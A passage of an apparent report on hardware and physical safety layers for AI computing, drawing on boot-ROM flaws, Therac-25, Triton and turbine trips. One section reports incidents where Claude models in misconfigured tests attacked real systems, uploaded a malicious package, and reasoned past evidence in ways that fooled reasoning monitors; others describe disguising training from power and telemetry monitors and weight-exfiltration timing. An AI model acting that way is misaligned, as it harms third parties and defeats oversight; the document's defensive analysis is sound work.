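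Petrie puts the counter inside the protected circuit. It starts at zero when the power comes on, rises only when a valid licence arrives, and falls with each operation, so resetting it to zero stops the chip. A controller outside the AI chip has less control over its input. Petrie and colleagues doubt how far their secure processor could rely on usage figures from an AI chip whose design is secret or too complicated to check. They think it could at least rely on its own clock and on the data that pass through it.

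### Flaws that no update can repair

MITRE's *CWE-1310* classes the inability to patch ROM code as a security weakness in itself, because engineers can never fix a flaw in that code on systems already in use. The argument for physical safety layers depends on this same property to make a controller trustworthy. Two families of mass-market chips illustrate the weakness.

In April 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. Boot ROM is the read-only code that a processor runs first. The Tegra's was supposed to let the console start only with approved firmware, but a fault in its recovery mode let someone with physical access run other code over a USB connection. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that the factory could make minor patches to this ROM, but that nobody could patch it after a device left the factory. According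 to MITRE, only newly manufactured consoles could include a fix.

The networking company Cisco also used the processor, and it released a software update that permanently disabled the recovery mode in its own products (Cisco, 2018). The faulty code stayed in the ROM, but attackers could no longer reach it. This fix works only if the owner installs the update, and an owner who wants to escape a limit has no reason to install it.

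Apple has had the problem twice. A flaw that became public in 2019 affected the boot ROM of its A5 to A11 chips, used in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about security flaws, concluded that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published a working attack on the boot ROM of the A12 and A13, which had been on sale since 2018 and 2019 (Paganini, 2026, *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*). Apple told SecurityWeek that the A14 and later chips do not have the flaw (*New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*), so removing the risk again requires a newer chip.

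All these attacks require physical access, and neither of the Apple attacks directly exposes a user's files. These limits offer some reassurance to phone owners, who are usually the victims, but less for AI chips, because the attacker may be the owner and already have physical access.

In each of these cases, the attackers got the processor to run unapproved code without altering the ROM, which still held the instruction to run only approved code. If reprogrammability depends on the rule a device applies rather than the rule it stores, these chips had been reprogrammable since they were made, though the public did not know it for years.

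MITRE suggests giving ROM a way to load authenticated patches, or reserving some fuses for small corrections. Both remedies are partial, because fuses have room for only a few short patches and the code that checks whether a patch is genuine can never itself be patched. Any way of loading patches also allows a message to change the rule. The patching mechanism can also be faulty. MITRE gives an example from HACK@DAC'21, a hardware security contest that used a deliberately flawed chip design. The chip had a permanent ROM and a patchable one, but both positions of the switch between them selected the permanent ROM.

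### Proving a small circuit correct

The best reply to these cases is that engineers can check a small fixed part far more thoroughly than a whole chip, and can do so before manufacture. The part could be very small. Petrie estimates that one block of the off-switch would need about 40,000 transistors, or about one two-millionth of the number in an H100. Most of them would be in a circuit of fewer than 9,000 logic gates that checks signatures.

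Engineers can prove that the design of a modest-sized circuit meets its specification for every input, whereas testing tries only some inputs. lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes such a proof for the processor core in OpenTitan. The proof establishes that the circuit design and a formal specification of RISC-V, the set of instructions the core is meant to carry out, will always produce the same sequence of memory operations if they receive equivalent inputs. It consists of about 900 properties. Software proves most of them by induction, showing that a property holds at the start and that if it holds at one step, or at two in a row, it also holds at the next.

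The computation takes less than 45 minutes on a good machine and uses only free software, so rival companies or governments could each run it themselves. That would matter for a safety device that several parties had to trust. lowRISC lists caveats it considers relatively minor about how the core fetches instructions, behaviour that the specification leaves open, and the core's exact configuration. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025), which covers a Microsoft variant of the same core, adds that no such verification proves a deployed processor correct in an absolute sense.

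A larger limitation is that a core proven to execute instructions correctly will still execute faulty ones. A proof like lowRISC's would not have prevented the flaws in the Nvidia and Apple boot ROMs, which were outside the processor core. Researchers have examined other parts of OpenTitan separately. According to IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification*, one group turned the security requirements of its one-time-programmable memory controller into properties that software could check, and found a potential leak that the OpenTitan team then patched. In *Formally Verifying the Correctness and Safety of OpenTitan Boot Code using CBMC*, Søndergaard and Jensen (2021) studied their own version of the boot code, written to correspond to OpenTitan's first stage.

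The most recent evidence comes from AI agents that search for flaws. MacDonald and colleagues gave such agents the design documents and security assumptions of three open root-of-trust projects, including OpenTitan and Caliptra. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, including the graphics processors used for AI. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the agents' findings as previously unknown security bugs. Five were in the circuit design of OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, at the top level, which connects the separate blocks. Bugs at that level are permanent in any chip already manufactured with them.

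Not all of these bugs would let an attacker in. MacDonald and colleagues also count missing safeguards against physical interference, such as a voltage spike that flips a bit. A proof about a circuit design holds only if the gates behave as designed, so it does not cover this kind of attack, and engineers have to add redundancy. OpenTitan's replaceable boot code represents true and false by two numbers that differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn a refusal into an approval.

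The same researchers tested how much the agents miss. They collected 34 security bugs that maintainers had fixed in Caliptra's core firmware between April and October 2026, and ran the agents on the March version, which still contained them. The agents found 17 of them using the better of two AI models. The March version has 37,000 lines of code, so even firmware built for security had at least one security bug for every 1,100 lines or so.

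These results support the reply, but only for parts much smaller than a root of trust. lowRISC could prove the core correct because the core has a precise specification, while the agents found bugs in the connections around it and in code that handles many kinds of message. An off-switch could likewise be proved correct while the parts of the chip around it have flaws. Petrie considers an attack that runs a program only on parts of the chip that no security block controls. The countermeasure is to audit the whole chip's layout, which is far more work than checking one block.

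A designer who wanted a permanent limit and high confidence in it would therefore wire in very little, perhaps a counter, a comparator and a switch, with no recovery mode and no code that interprets messages. Such a limit could become outdated, but each feature that would keep it current, such as signed licences or replaceable keys, adds circuitry that must be checked and lets somebody change how much the chip may do by sending it a message.

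## Protection kept out of software, in industrial plants and data centres

A limit that no message can change is of little use if the same fault or attack can defeat both it and the machine's main controller. If the software that runs a boiler also controls its safety valve, a single bug could overheat the boiler and keep the valve shut. A spring-loaded relief valve avoids this problem because the steam itself pushes it open, whatever the software is doing. If the valve's disc has an area of 10 square centimetres and the spring presses on it with 1,000 newtons, the valve opens when the steam reaches 10 bar above atmospheric pressure.

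Two protective layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail for the same reason. American regulators have asked reactor makers to look for such failures since 1969, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use to review digital safety systems.

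### How a shared cause undoes a second layer

Suppose a plant has two protective layers, and each fails on one in 100 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the layer has to act. If the layers are independent, both fail on one in 10,000 demands (1/100 × 1/100). If all their failures have the same cause, they fail together on one in 100 demands, so the second layer adds no protection.

Most real systems lie somewhere in between. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, that cause disables both layers on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of demands. Their other failures coincide on only 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of demands. The total is about 0.0011, or once in 925 demands, which is more than ten times the rate for independent layers. A third layer exposed to the same cause would hardly help, because the cause would still disable all three on 0.001 of demands.

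This arithmetic assumes that failures happen by chance. An attacker looks for a shared cause of failure and triggers it, so defeating the protection takes little more effort than finding that cause. If an AI agent administers a cluster, its administrator rights may already give it such a cause.

The NRC considers digital systems vulnerable if their redundant parts have identical designs, run identical copies of software, or depend on each other in ways nobody has identified. It counts both firmware and the logic of devices programmed in a hardware description language as software. Chip designers also use this kind of language to specify fixed circuits. If ten thousand chips had the same off-switch, a single design mistake could disable it on all of them, even if the switch were hardwired.

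A common cause can also make protective systems act when nothing is wrong, which the NRC calls spurious operation. Spurious operation of off-switches could stop thousands of chips at once during legitimate work.

### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. Only eleven were in use, but between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal.

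Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, traced the problem partly to hardware protections that AECL had left out. For the earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20, AECL and a French partner had added a computer to machines that could already work without one, and had kept the standard hardware protections. The Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the scanning that spreads the electron beam over the treatment area, as well as mechanical interlocks. In the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware.

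The Therac-20's software contained the same error that contributed to two Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Nobody was hurt, and the error went unrecognised until after the Therac-25 accidents. The machines differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it does show hardware interlocks limiting the effects of a software fault that nobody knew about.

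AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong beam energy at 10^-11, with no justification. Such calculations can make two layers seem independent by omitting what they have in common.

Hardware also failed in the accidents. The chambers that measured the dose saturated under an unscanned, high-current beam and gave a low reading, so the fault that injured the patient also disabled the instrument that should have detected it. A protective sensor therefore has to work under the abnormal conditions it exists to detect.

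The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe. The remedies included a hardware circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and stops the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner quote an FDA official, Ed Miller, who could not say that AECL had found every software problem but was confident that the added hardware and software features would prevent catastrophic results. An independent layer is valuable because it can limit harm from bugs that nobody has found.

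Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the Therac-25 accidents on a single cause. AECL also responded slowly to reports of injuries, and repeatedly assumed that correcting the latest fault had made the machine safe. Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. Nearly 25 years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

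### A safety controller that attackers could reprogram

Many industrial plants have a separate protective layer, called a safety instrumented system. It has its own controllers, which shut the plant down if the process becomes dangerous. These controllers are usually programmable.

In 2017, attackers installed malicious software called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers moved through the plant's office and operations networks to the safety system, where Triton altered the firmware in the controllers' memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of the system. They failed because bugs in Triton caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and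 the plant shut down automatically. Investigators then found the malware.

The controllers had a physical safeguard, a key switch on the front panel. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, advises owners to turn it to the "program" position only when changing the controller's program, and then to remove the key. According to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*, the security company Dragos found that the switch was in the program position during the attack. The safety system was also connected to the operations network, against recommended practice. The plant could have kept the layers apart by turning the switch out of the program position and leaving the safety system off that network.

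Disabling a safety system does not by itself cause an accident. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security passed on an American assessment that a process that is working correctly will continue to do so, and that the danger arises when an attacker also disrupts the process. If the safety and control systems were independent, the attacker would have to break into each separately, but at this plant the same chain of networks led to both.

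The FBI recommends isolating safety systems on their own networks, sending any data out through one-way gateways, checking the physical keys regularly, and sounding an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. These measures make a programmable safety system harder to reach, but they work only while staff maintain them.

### Overspeed trips and the case against mechanical protection

The steam turbine in a power station descends directly from the engine Watt had to regulate. If its generator suddenly loses its connection to the grid, the turbine speeds up within seconds and may throw its blades through the casing. To prevent this, an overspeed trip shuts off the steam if the normal speed control fails.

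In a common mechanical trip, a spring holds a small weight in place inside the shaft. The outward force on the weight is mω²r, where m is its mass, ω the shaft's speed and r the distance from the shaft's axis to the weight's centre of mass. A 10 per cent rise in speed increases this force by 21 per cent (1.1² = 1.21), enough to overcome the spring. As the weight moves outward, r increases and so does the force. The designer makes this increase larger than the spring's added resistance, so the weight flies all the way out rather than settling at an intermediate position like Watt's balls. It then strikes a lever that releases the oil pressure holding the steam valves open, and the valves close without any software.

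Devices without code still fail, and they can fail together. On 9 November 1991, three solenoid valves, which are moved by electromagnets, failed at the same time in the overspeed protection system of the Salem 2 nuclear plant in New Jersey, and the turbine destroyed itself. The accident caused explosions and fires and closed the plant for six months, but it injured nobody and released no radioactivity.

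In *Operating Experience Feedback Report*, a 1995 review for the NRC, Ornstein compared the accident with earlier predictions. The turbine's manufacturer had put the chance of the turbine throwing out debris, mainly because of overspeed, at between one in ten million and one in a million per year. Operating experience, based on the one destructive overspeed at Salem, suggested about one in a thousand. A single accident is weak evidence, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for one event in about 1,000 turbine-years starts at 2.5 × 10^-5 per year, 25 times the top of the manufacturer's range.

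The tests at many plants could not have revealed the problem. Staff tested redundant parts together, so one working valve could hide the failure of another. Some tests also disabled protective equipment without providing a backup. Ornstein found that staff had underestimated how sensitive the valves were to contaminated oil and how soon they wore out. Earlier malfunctions, including one at Salem itself, had given warning.

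The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry research body, goes further in *Turbine Overspeed Trip Modernization* (2006) and advises owners to replace mechanical trips. It considers these weight-and-spring devices obsolete and burdensome to maintain. To test one fully, operators have to run the turbine faster than normal, and insurers' data suggested that about half of recent turbine losses had occurred during such tests. Operators can test an electronic trip by feeding it a false speed signal while the turbine runs normally. Electronic trips also hold their set point more accurately and can report their own faults.

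Oil-industry standards have moved the same way. According to Control Engineering's *Pushing machines to the limit*, American Petroleum Institute standards require the primary and emergency overspeed controls to be electronic and fully independent of each other. Operations Engineer adds that the detection system must serve no other purpose and share no components with the control system. It has three measuring circuits, and the turbine stops when at least two detect overspeed.

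If each circuit independently fails once in 100 demands, the chance that two or more fail together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

or about one in 3,400. The arrangement also prevents one faulty circuit from stopping the turbine unnecessarily, and lets staff test one circuit while the other two stand guard. It gives no protection against a programming error in all three circuits.

EPRI makes a strong case against mechanical trips where the danger is wear, neglect or accident. It acknowledges that digital trips bring new failure modes, and the Triton attack later showed that an attacker could compromise a programmable safety system. An AI safety layer has to guard against attackers and perhaps against the AI itself. A dedicated electronic trip with fixed logic and no network connection would keep most of the advantages EPRI describes without giving an attacker a program to alter.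 Each part would still need to be tested separately and regularly.

### What regulators and safety engineers now advise

Nuclear regulators do not require mechanical protection. American design rules require two independent systems, based on different design principles, for controlling a reactor's reaction. One must use control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow the reaction. The rules for digital safety systems are more flexible. The applicant must identify possible common-cause failures and show that each one is preventable, manageable or too small a risk to matter. If the applicant cannot show this for a significant risk, the plant must have a different means of protection that the same failure is unlikely to disable.

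The NRC lets that backup perform the same function or another one, and accepts either automatic or manual operation. The plant must also have independent displays and manual controls for its most important safety functions, or an equally safe alternative, but the controls do not have to be hardwired. In 2023 the Commission agreed to consider risk-based arguments for omitting a separate automatic backup. NRC staff still recognise the advantage of simplicity. They warn in their guidance that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, nobody can fully test a digital system or know all the ways it might fail.

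The NRC also examines how a command reaches the equipment that carries it out. If the signal to shut down a reactor can arrive only through the ordinary control equipment, reviewers must hold everything on that path to the strictest standard. An off-switch for a data centre deserves the same treatment, because a button that only signals a building-management program to cut the power still depends on software.

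Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed cyber-informed engineering, in which engineers assume that an attacker may get past the digital defences. The laboratory's 2025 report, *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, describes "engineered controls" that prevent or limit unacceptable physical consequences. A relief valve, for example, limits the pressure even if an attacker controls the pump. The laboratory also includes controls in algorithms, so its category is broader than devices without code.

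Idaho National Laboratory ranks protective measures by how effective they are. It advises engineers to first try to eliminate the hazard, replace it with something safer or build in an engineered control. It considers written procedures cheaper but less effective, and puts measures that only shield people from the consequences in a separate category. By this ranking, removing a network cable is better than telling staff or an AI model not to use it. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents the approach as an addition to ordinary cybersecurity, not a replacement.

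### Physical controls in a data centre

A data centre has several places for controls outside the chips and their software. Most of the equipment already exists, though operators installed much of it for other purposes.

| Control | Present use | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power disconnect | common, mainly for fire and electrical safety | all computing that draws power through it | chips with another power source; computing at other sites |
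| Circuit breaker or fuse | in every data centre | current above its rating | any computing that needs less current |
| Absent network link | classified networks and some industrial ones | all traffic that would use the link | traffic by another route, such as a USB stick; harmful work inside |
| One-way data link | some power plants and military networks | traffic in one direction | anything sent in the permitted direction |
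| Limit on outgoing bandwidth | usually a software setting; a physically slow link is possible | rapid copying of large files | short messages; slow theft |

Cutting the mains supply would not immediately stop most data centres, because batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards. A disconnect therefore has to sit between the chips and all of these sources. One suitable part is a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed against a spring. If someone presses a button or cuts the wire, the electromagnet loses its current and the spring opens the switch. This design is fail-safe, but a loose wire could also stop the whole site, which is the spurious operation that the NRC warns about.

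Many modern breakers and power units accept commands over a network, and a program that can switch them off may also be able to switch them back on. A designer can prevent this by letting software open the contactor but requiring a person at the panel to close it. An intruder could then cause an outage but could not undo a shutdown.

A traditional circuit breaker resembles Watt's governor more closely than anything else in a data centre. Excess current heats a metal strip until it bends and releases a spring-loaded switch. As in the governor, no signal passes between the measurement and the action. But breakers protect wiring, and electricians choose ratings high enough for every chip to run at full power. Lower-rated breakers would limit how many chips could run near full power at once, although power is only a rough guide to what the chips are computing.

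Network links allow more selective control. A one-way link can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no instruction can make the receiver transmit. Industrial plants use such links to send measurements out of a protected network without letting commands in. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, requires a link that only lets data in. Training data could enter through this link, and staff could later carry the finished weights out on a guarded drive. A model that serves customers cannot work this way because its answers have to leave the building.

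For such a service, the remaining option is to make the outgoing link slow. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the flow of data out of the systems that hold its model weights. Network equipment usually enforces such limits through settings, so an intruder with enough access could raise them. A link whose hardware cannot transmit any faster would prevent this.

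A popular service, however, needs a fairly fast link. If 10,000 users each receive 50 tokens (short pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes per token, the service sends 2 megabytes per second. A thief who took over the whole link could copy the example model in about six days. Using only a tenth of the capacity, to avoid attention, would take about two months. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve both times.

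The limit mainly gives another layer time to act. For example, staff using OpenAI's monitor have up to 30 minutes before they must pause suspicious activity. In that time, a 10-gigabit link could carry 2.25 terabytes, more than two copies of the example model, while a 1-megabit link could carry 225 megabytes, about 0.02 per cent of one copy. A slow link protects much less against cyberattacks, because the commands for an attack may be only a few kilobytes long.

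### A test network that was online by mistake

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to find a secret piece of information on a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the test environments and left them online.

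In the most serious incident, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In a third, an internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

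The misconfiguration opened a network connection and made the prompts false, so the models began with wrong information about whether their actions could hurt anyone. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had also left off the cyber safeguards that accompany its released models, relying on isolation to make that safe. One mistake therefore removed the barrier on which both the prompts and the decision to leave off the safeguards depended.

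Anthropic does not think the false prompts fully explain what the models did. Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet but kept reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, it kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning and recklessness.

The same reasoning could have defeated a second layer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The monitors and the model would have made the same mistake for the same reason, as in a common-cause failure. However, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and the cyber safeguards on a released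 model would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth.

With no cable or radio link to the internet, the package could not have reached PyPI, whatever the prompt stated, the model believed or a monitor concluded. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Disconnection would not have made the models less reckless, however, and Anthropic regards secure infrastructure as only one of several necessary layers. It wants its models to behave properly even when the other layers fail.

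The environments also show why isolation needs testing. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, having missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts. Someone could have checked the isolation before each test by trying to reach an outside address. Checking that a cable is absent is easier than checking a network configuration, although someone can still plug one in, as at the Triton plant.

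Software isolation can fail even when nobody misconfigures it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face had first broken out of an isolated test environment. There must therefore have been a physical route to the internet, blocked only by software or settings.

Complete disconnection makes some tests harder to run and rules out others. If the model runs on one company's servers and the test targets on another's, both have to move onto one closed network so that commands and replies can pass between them. Other tests need the internet, and physical isolation gives no protection once the people in charge decide to connect the machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August,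 in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it access.

### When the weights are already elsewhere

A disconnect works only at the site where it is installed. If someone has copied a model's weights to another site, cutting the power at the original data centre stops the copy there but leaves the other running. Cutting the original site's network connection also comes too late, because the stolen copy no longer needs it.

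Running a copy takes far less equipment than training the model did. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model in the earlier example would fit in the combined memory of 13 of them, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. The servers could handle only a limited number of users, but they would fit in a single rack, draw roughly 20 kilowatts, and be much harder to find than a cluster of 100,000 chips. An off-switch inside the chips could stop the copy only if the thief ran it on chips that had one.

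## What a physical device could measure in AI computing

Watt's governor measures the speed of the shaft that turns the flywheel. Too much speed makes an engine dangerous because the stress in the flywheel's rim grows with the square of its speed. Doubling the speed quadruples the stress, and a fast enough engine bursts the rim.

The danger from an AI model depends on what the model can do and on what people, or the model acting as an agent, do with it. No sensor can measure either. A training run of 10^26 operations might produce a weather model or a model that can plan cyberattacks, and the chips would perform much the same multiplications for both. The second premise, that the danger passes through a physical quantity a device can sense and cut, therefore holds for AI only if some measurable quantity is a proxy for the danger.

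### Computing as a stand-in for danger

Safety devices often respond to a stand-in for the hazard. A boiler's fusible plug responds to temperature, although the hazard is low water, which uncovers the metal above the furnace. The plug works because this metal overheats quickly once uncovered but seldom overheats while water covers it.

Proposals for AI usually measure the amount of computing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case on computing being detectable, excludable and quantifiable, three properties that Ansari also lists, and on the small number of companies that make the chips. O'Gara and colleagues add that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so controls on them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

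These properties make computing easy to regulate, but they do not show that the amount of computing indicates how dangerous a model is. Advocates rely on scaling laws to make that link, citing the observation that a model's performance improves predictably as developers increase computing, data and model size. *AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, calls more computing the key to AI progress but also counts algorithms and data as important. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives another reason to accept an indirect measure of danger. Tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, whereas a limit on computing takes effect before the model exists.

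That is an advantage, but a scaling law describes what more computing achieves with a given method. When the method improves, the same performance takes less computing, so a fixed limit on computing no longer corresponds to the capability it was meant to prevent. A fusible plug doesn't have this problem, because the temperature at which iron weakens doesn't change.

### Eight measurable quantities

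| Quantity | Could a fixed device sense it? | What it indicates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | yes, with a current coil or a circuit breaker | the most computing that could be under way, and often its rhythm | the exact amount of computing; its purpose |
| Heat | yes, with a bimetal strip or, from outside, an infrared camera | energy use, after a delay | short bursts; the effect of better cooling |
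| Clock cycles | yes, with a simple counter | how long and how fast the chip has run | how much work it did in each cycle |
| Operations | yes, but only inside the chip | the amount of arithmetic | the quality of the algorithm; the purpose |
| Memory traffic | yes, with a counter on the memory connection | how fast a model can produce text | arithmetic on data already in the chip |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth | yes, and a designer can also make the link physically slow | whether chips are working as one cluster | training methods that communicate rarely |
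| Elapsed time | yes, with an oscillator, a counter and a battery | the most the chip could have done | whether it did anything |
| Location | no, because it needs outside servers | who probably controls the chip | everything about the computing |

Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so a heat sensor provides much the same information as a power meter, but later and less precisely. The heat sensor is also easier to circumvent. If a switch cut the power whenever the chip reached 80°C, an owner could run the chip harder by cooling it with colder water.

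Counting clock cycles is nearly as simple as counting shaft revolutions, but the amount of work done in a cycle varies. Chips can store numbers in formats of different lengths, and shorter formats are less precise but faster. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak rates of Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, as 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. At the same clock speed, the chip can therefore do up to 32 times as many operations in the same number of cycles when it uses the shorter format.

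Counting operations avoids that problem and comes closest to measuring what the law regulates. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware.

Counting operations, even perfectly, is a poor way to measure some uses of a finished model. To produce one token for one user, a chip reads every weight from memory and performs about two operations on each. An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second, so a model with 70 billion one-byte weights can produce about 48 tokens per second. That takes 6.7 × 10^12 operations per second, or 0.7 per cent of the chip's peak. A cap at 1 per cent of peak arithmetic would not slow this user's model, although it would badly slow a chip that served many users at once. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced an index that also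 accounts for memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* treats memory traffic and bandwidth as secondary checks because they are too complex and variable to provide a clear trigger.

Elapsed time is the easiest total to measure. An H100 can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, so a chip that stops after 30 days cannot exceed that number. But the 30 days include any time the chip sits idle.

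A chip cannot sense its own location. In the method Ansari describes, trusted servers send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must come from within 1,500 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless the chip's secret key is elsewhere. The method depends on a network, a secret key and several dozen servers, so it has little in common with a governor.

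### How much computing a power meter can reveal

Power is the most attractive candidate for a device outside the chip, because the reading does not pass through anything the owner programs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe a chip's power draw as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ is the power used for everything else. If r were constant, a meter would reveal F. On an A100, however, r ranged from 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit operations on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit operations on data chosen to use a lot of energy. Most of this 25-fold range came from the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, r varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mainly because some data make more of the chip's transistors switch.

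An operator could use this variation to hide work. Suppose the operator declares 16-bit work that takes up 42 per cent of an A100's capacity. If that work runs on data that use little energy, the energy saved can power secret 8-bit work while total consumption still looks consistent with the declaration. The declared work leaves 58 per cent of the time free, and 8-bit operations run twice as fast, so in the theoretical worst case the secret work could reach 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity over the period. In an actual attack, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

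Inspectors could lower the worst case to 0.059 if they re-ran the declared work and knew the chip's clock speed. That figure also assumes that the hidden work resembles a real language model and that the chip never sits cold. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. The measurements cover only single chips, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole site.

Limiting a site's computing takes less information than inspecting it. To guarantee that a site never exceeds a certain number of operations per second, a designer only has to know the lowest possible energy per operation, because dividing the power limit by that figure gives the chips' maximum rate. But a breaker chosen this way for A100s would hold users of the operations that use the most energy to a twenty-fifth of the permitted rate. The lowest energy per operation also falls with each generation of chips, so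 the same breaker would allow more computing after every upgrade.

### Telling training from other work

Many proposed rules restrict training but not the use of finished models, so enforcing them requires a way to tell the two apart. Ansari reports that classifiers using power, network, processor and memory readings identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, in settings where nobody disguised their work. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

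Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine built-in readings from Nvidia chips once a second over 1,404 runs. A classifier using these readings distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The researchers then spent five rounds devising ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to recognise them. It detected 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest disguises, which came from an attacker who had studied an earlier version of it and used tricks that were new to the classifier. These results depend on the readings being genuine, and an owner who controls the software could forge them.

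An external sensor removes that weakness. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in their detector's training data. Training is recognisable mainly because each step updates the model's weights, which causes a dip in power. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The best one scattered small updates through long stretches of inference. A detector that had not been trained on this method caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

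A meter for a whole site is easier to install. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power draw pulses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a detector that follows this pulse as its rate changes. It found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute recordings. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step and escaped detection for a full day in 13 per cent of runs. In a small experiment, however, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 per cent more computing. Other periodic work can also set off the detector, because it responds to any regular schedule, and a battery between the chips and the meter could flatten the pulse.

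Together, these studies suggest that inspectors could catch most disguised training, and that hiding it would be expensive. They give less support to an automatic cut-out. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would shut down a law-abiding site about three times a day. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining many recordings before raising an alarm, which takes hours in some cases. A fixed device would also fall behind as new disguises appeared. Rahman and Tajdari had to retrain their classifier, which consists of 400 decision trees, whenever they invented new disguises. Building those trees into a circuit would prevent any message from corrupting them, but it would also rule out the updates needed to detect new disguises.

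### A limit on rate and a limit on total

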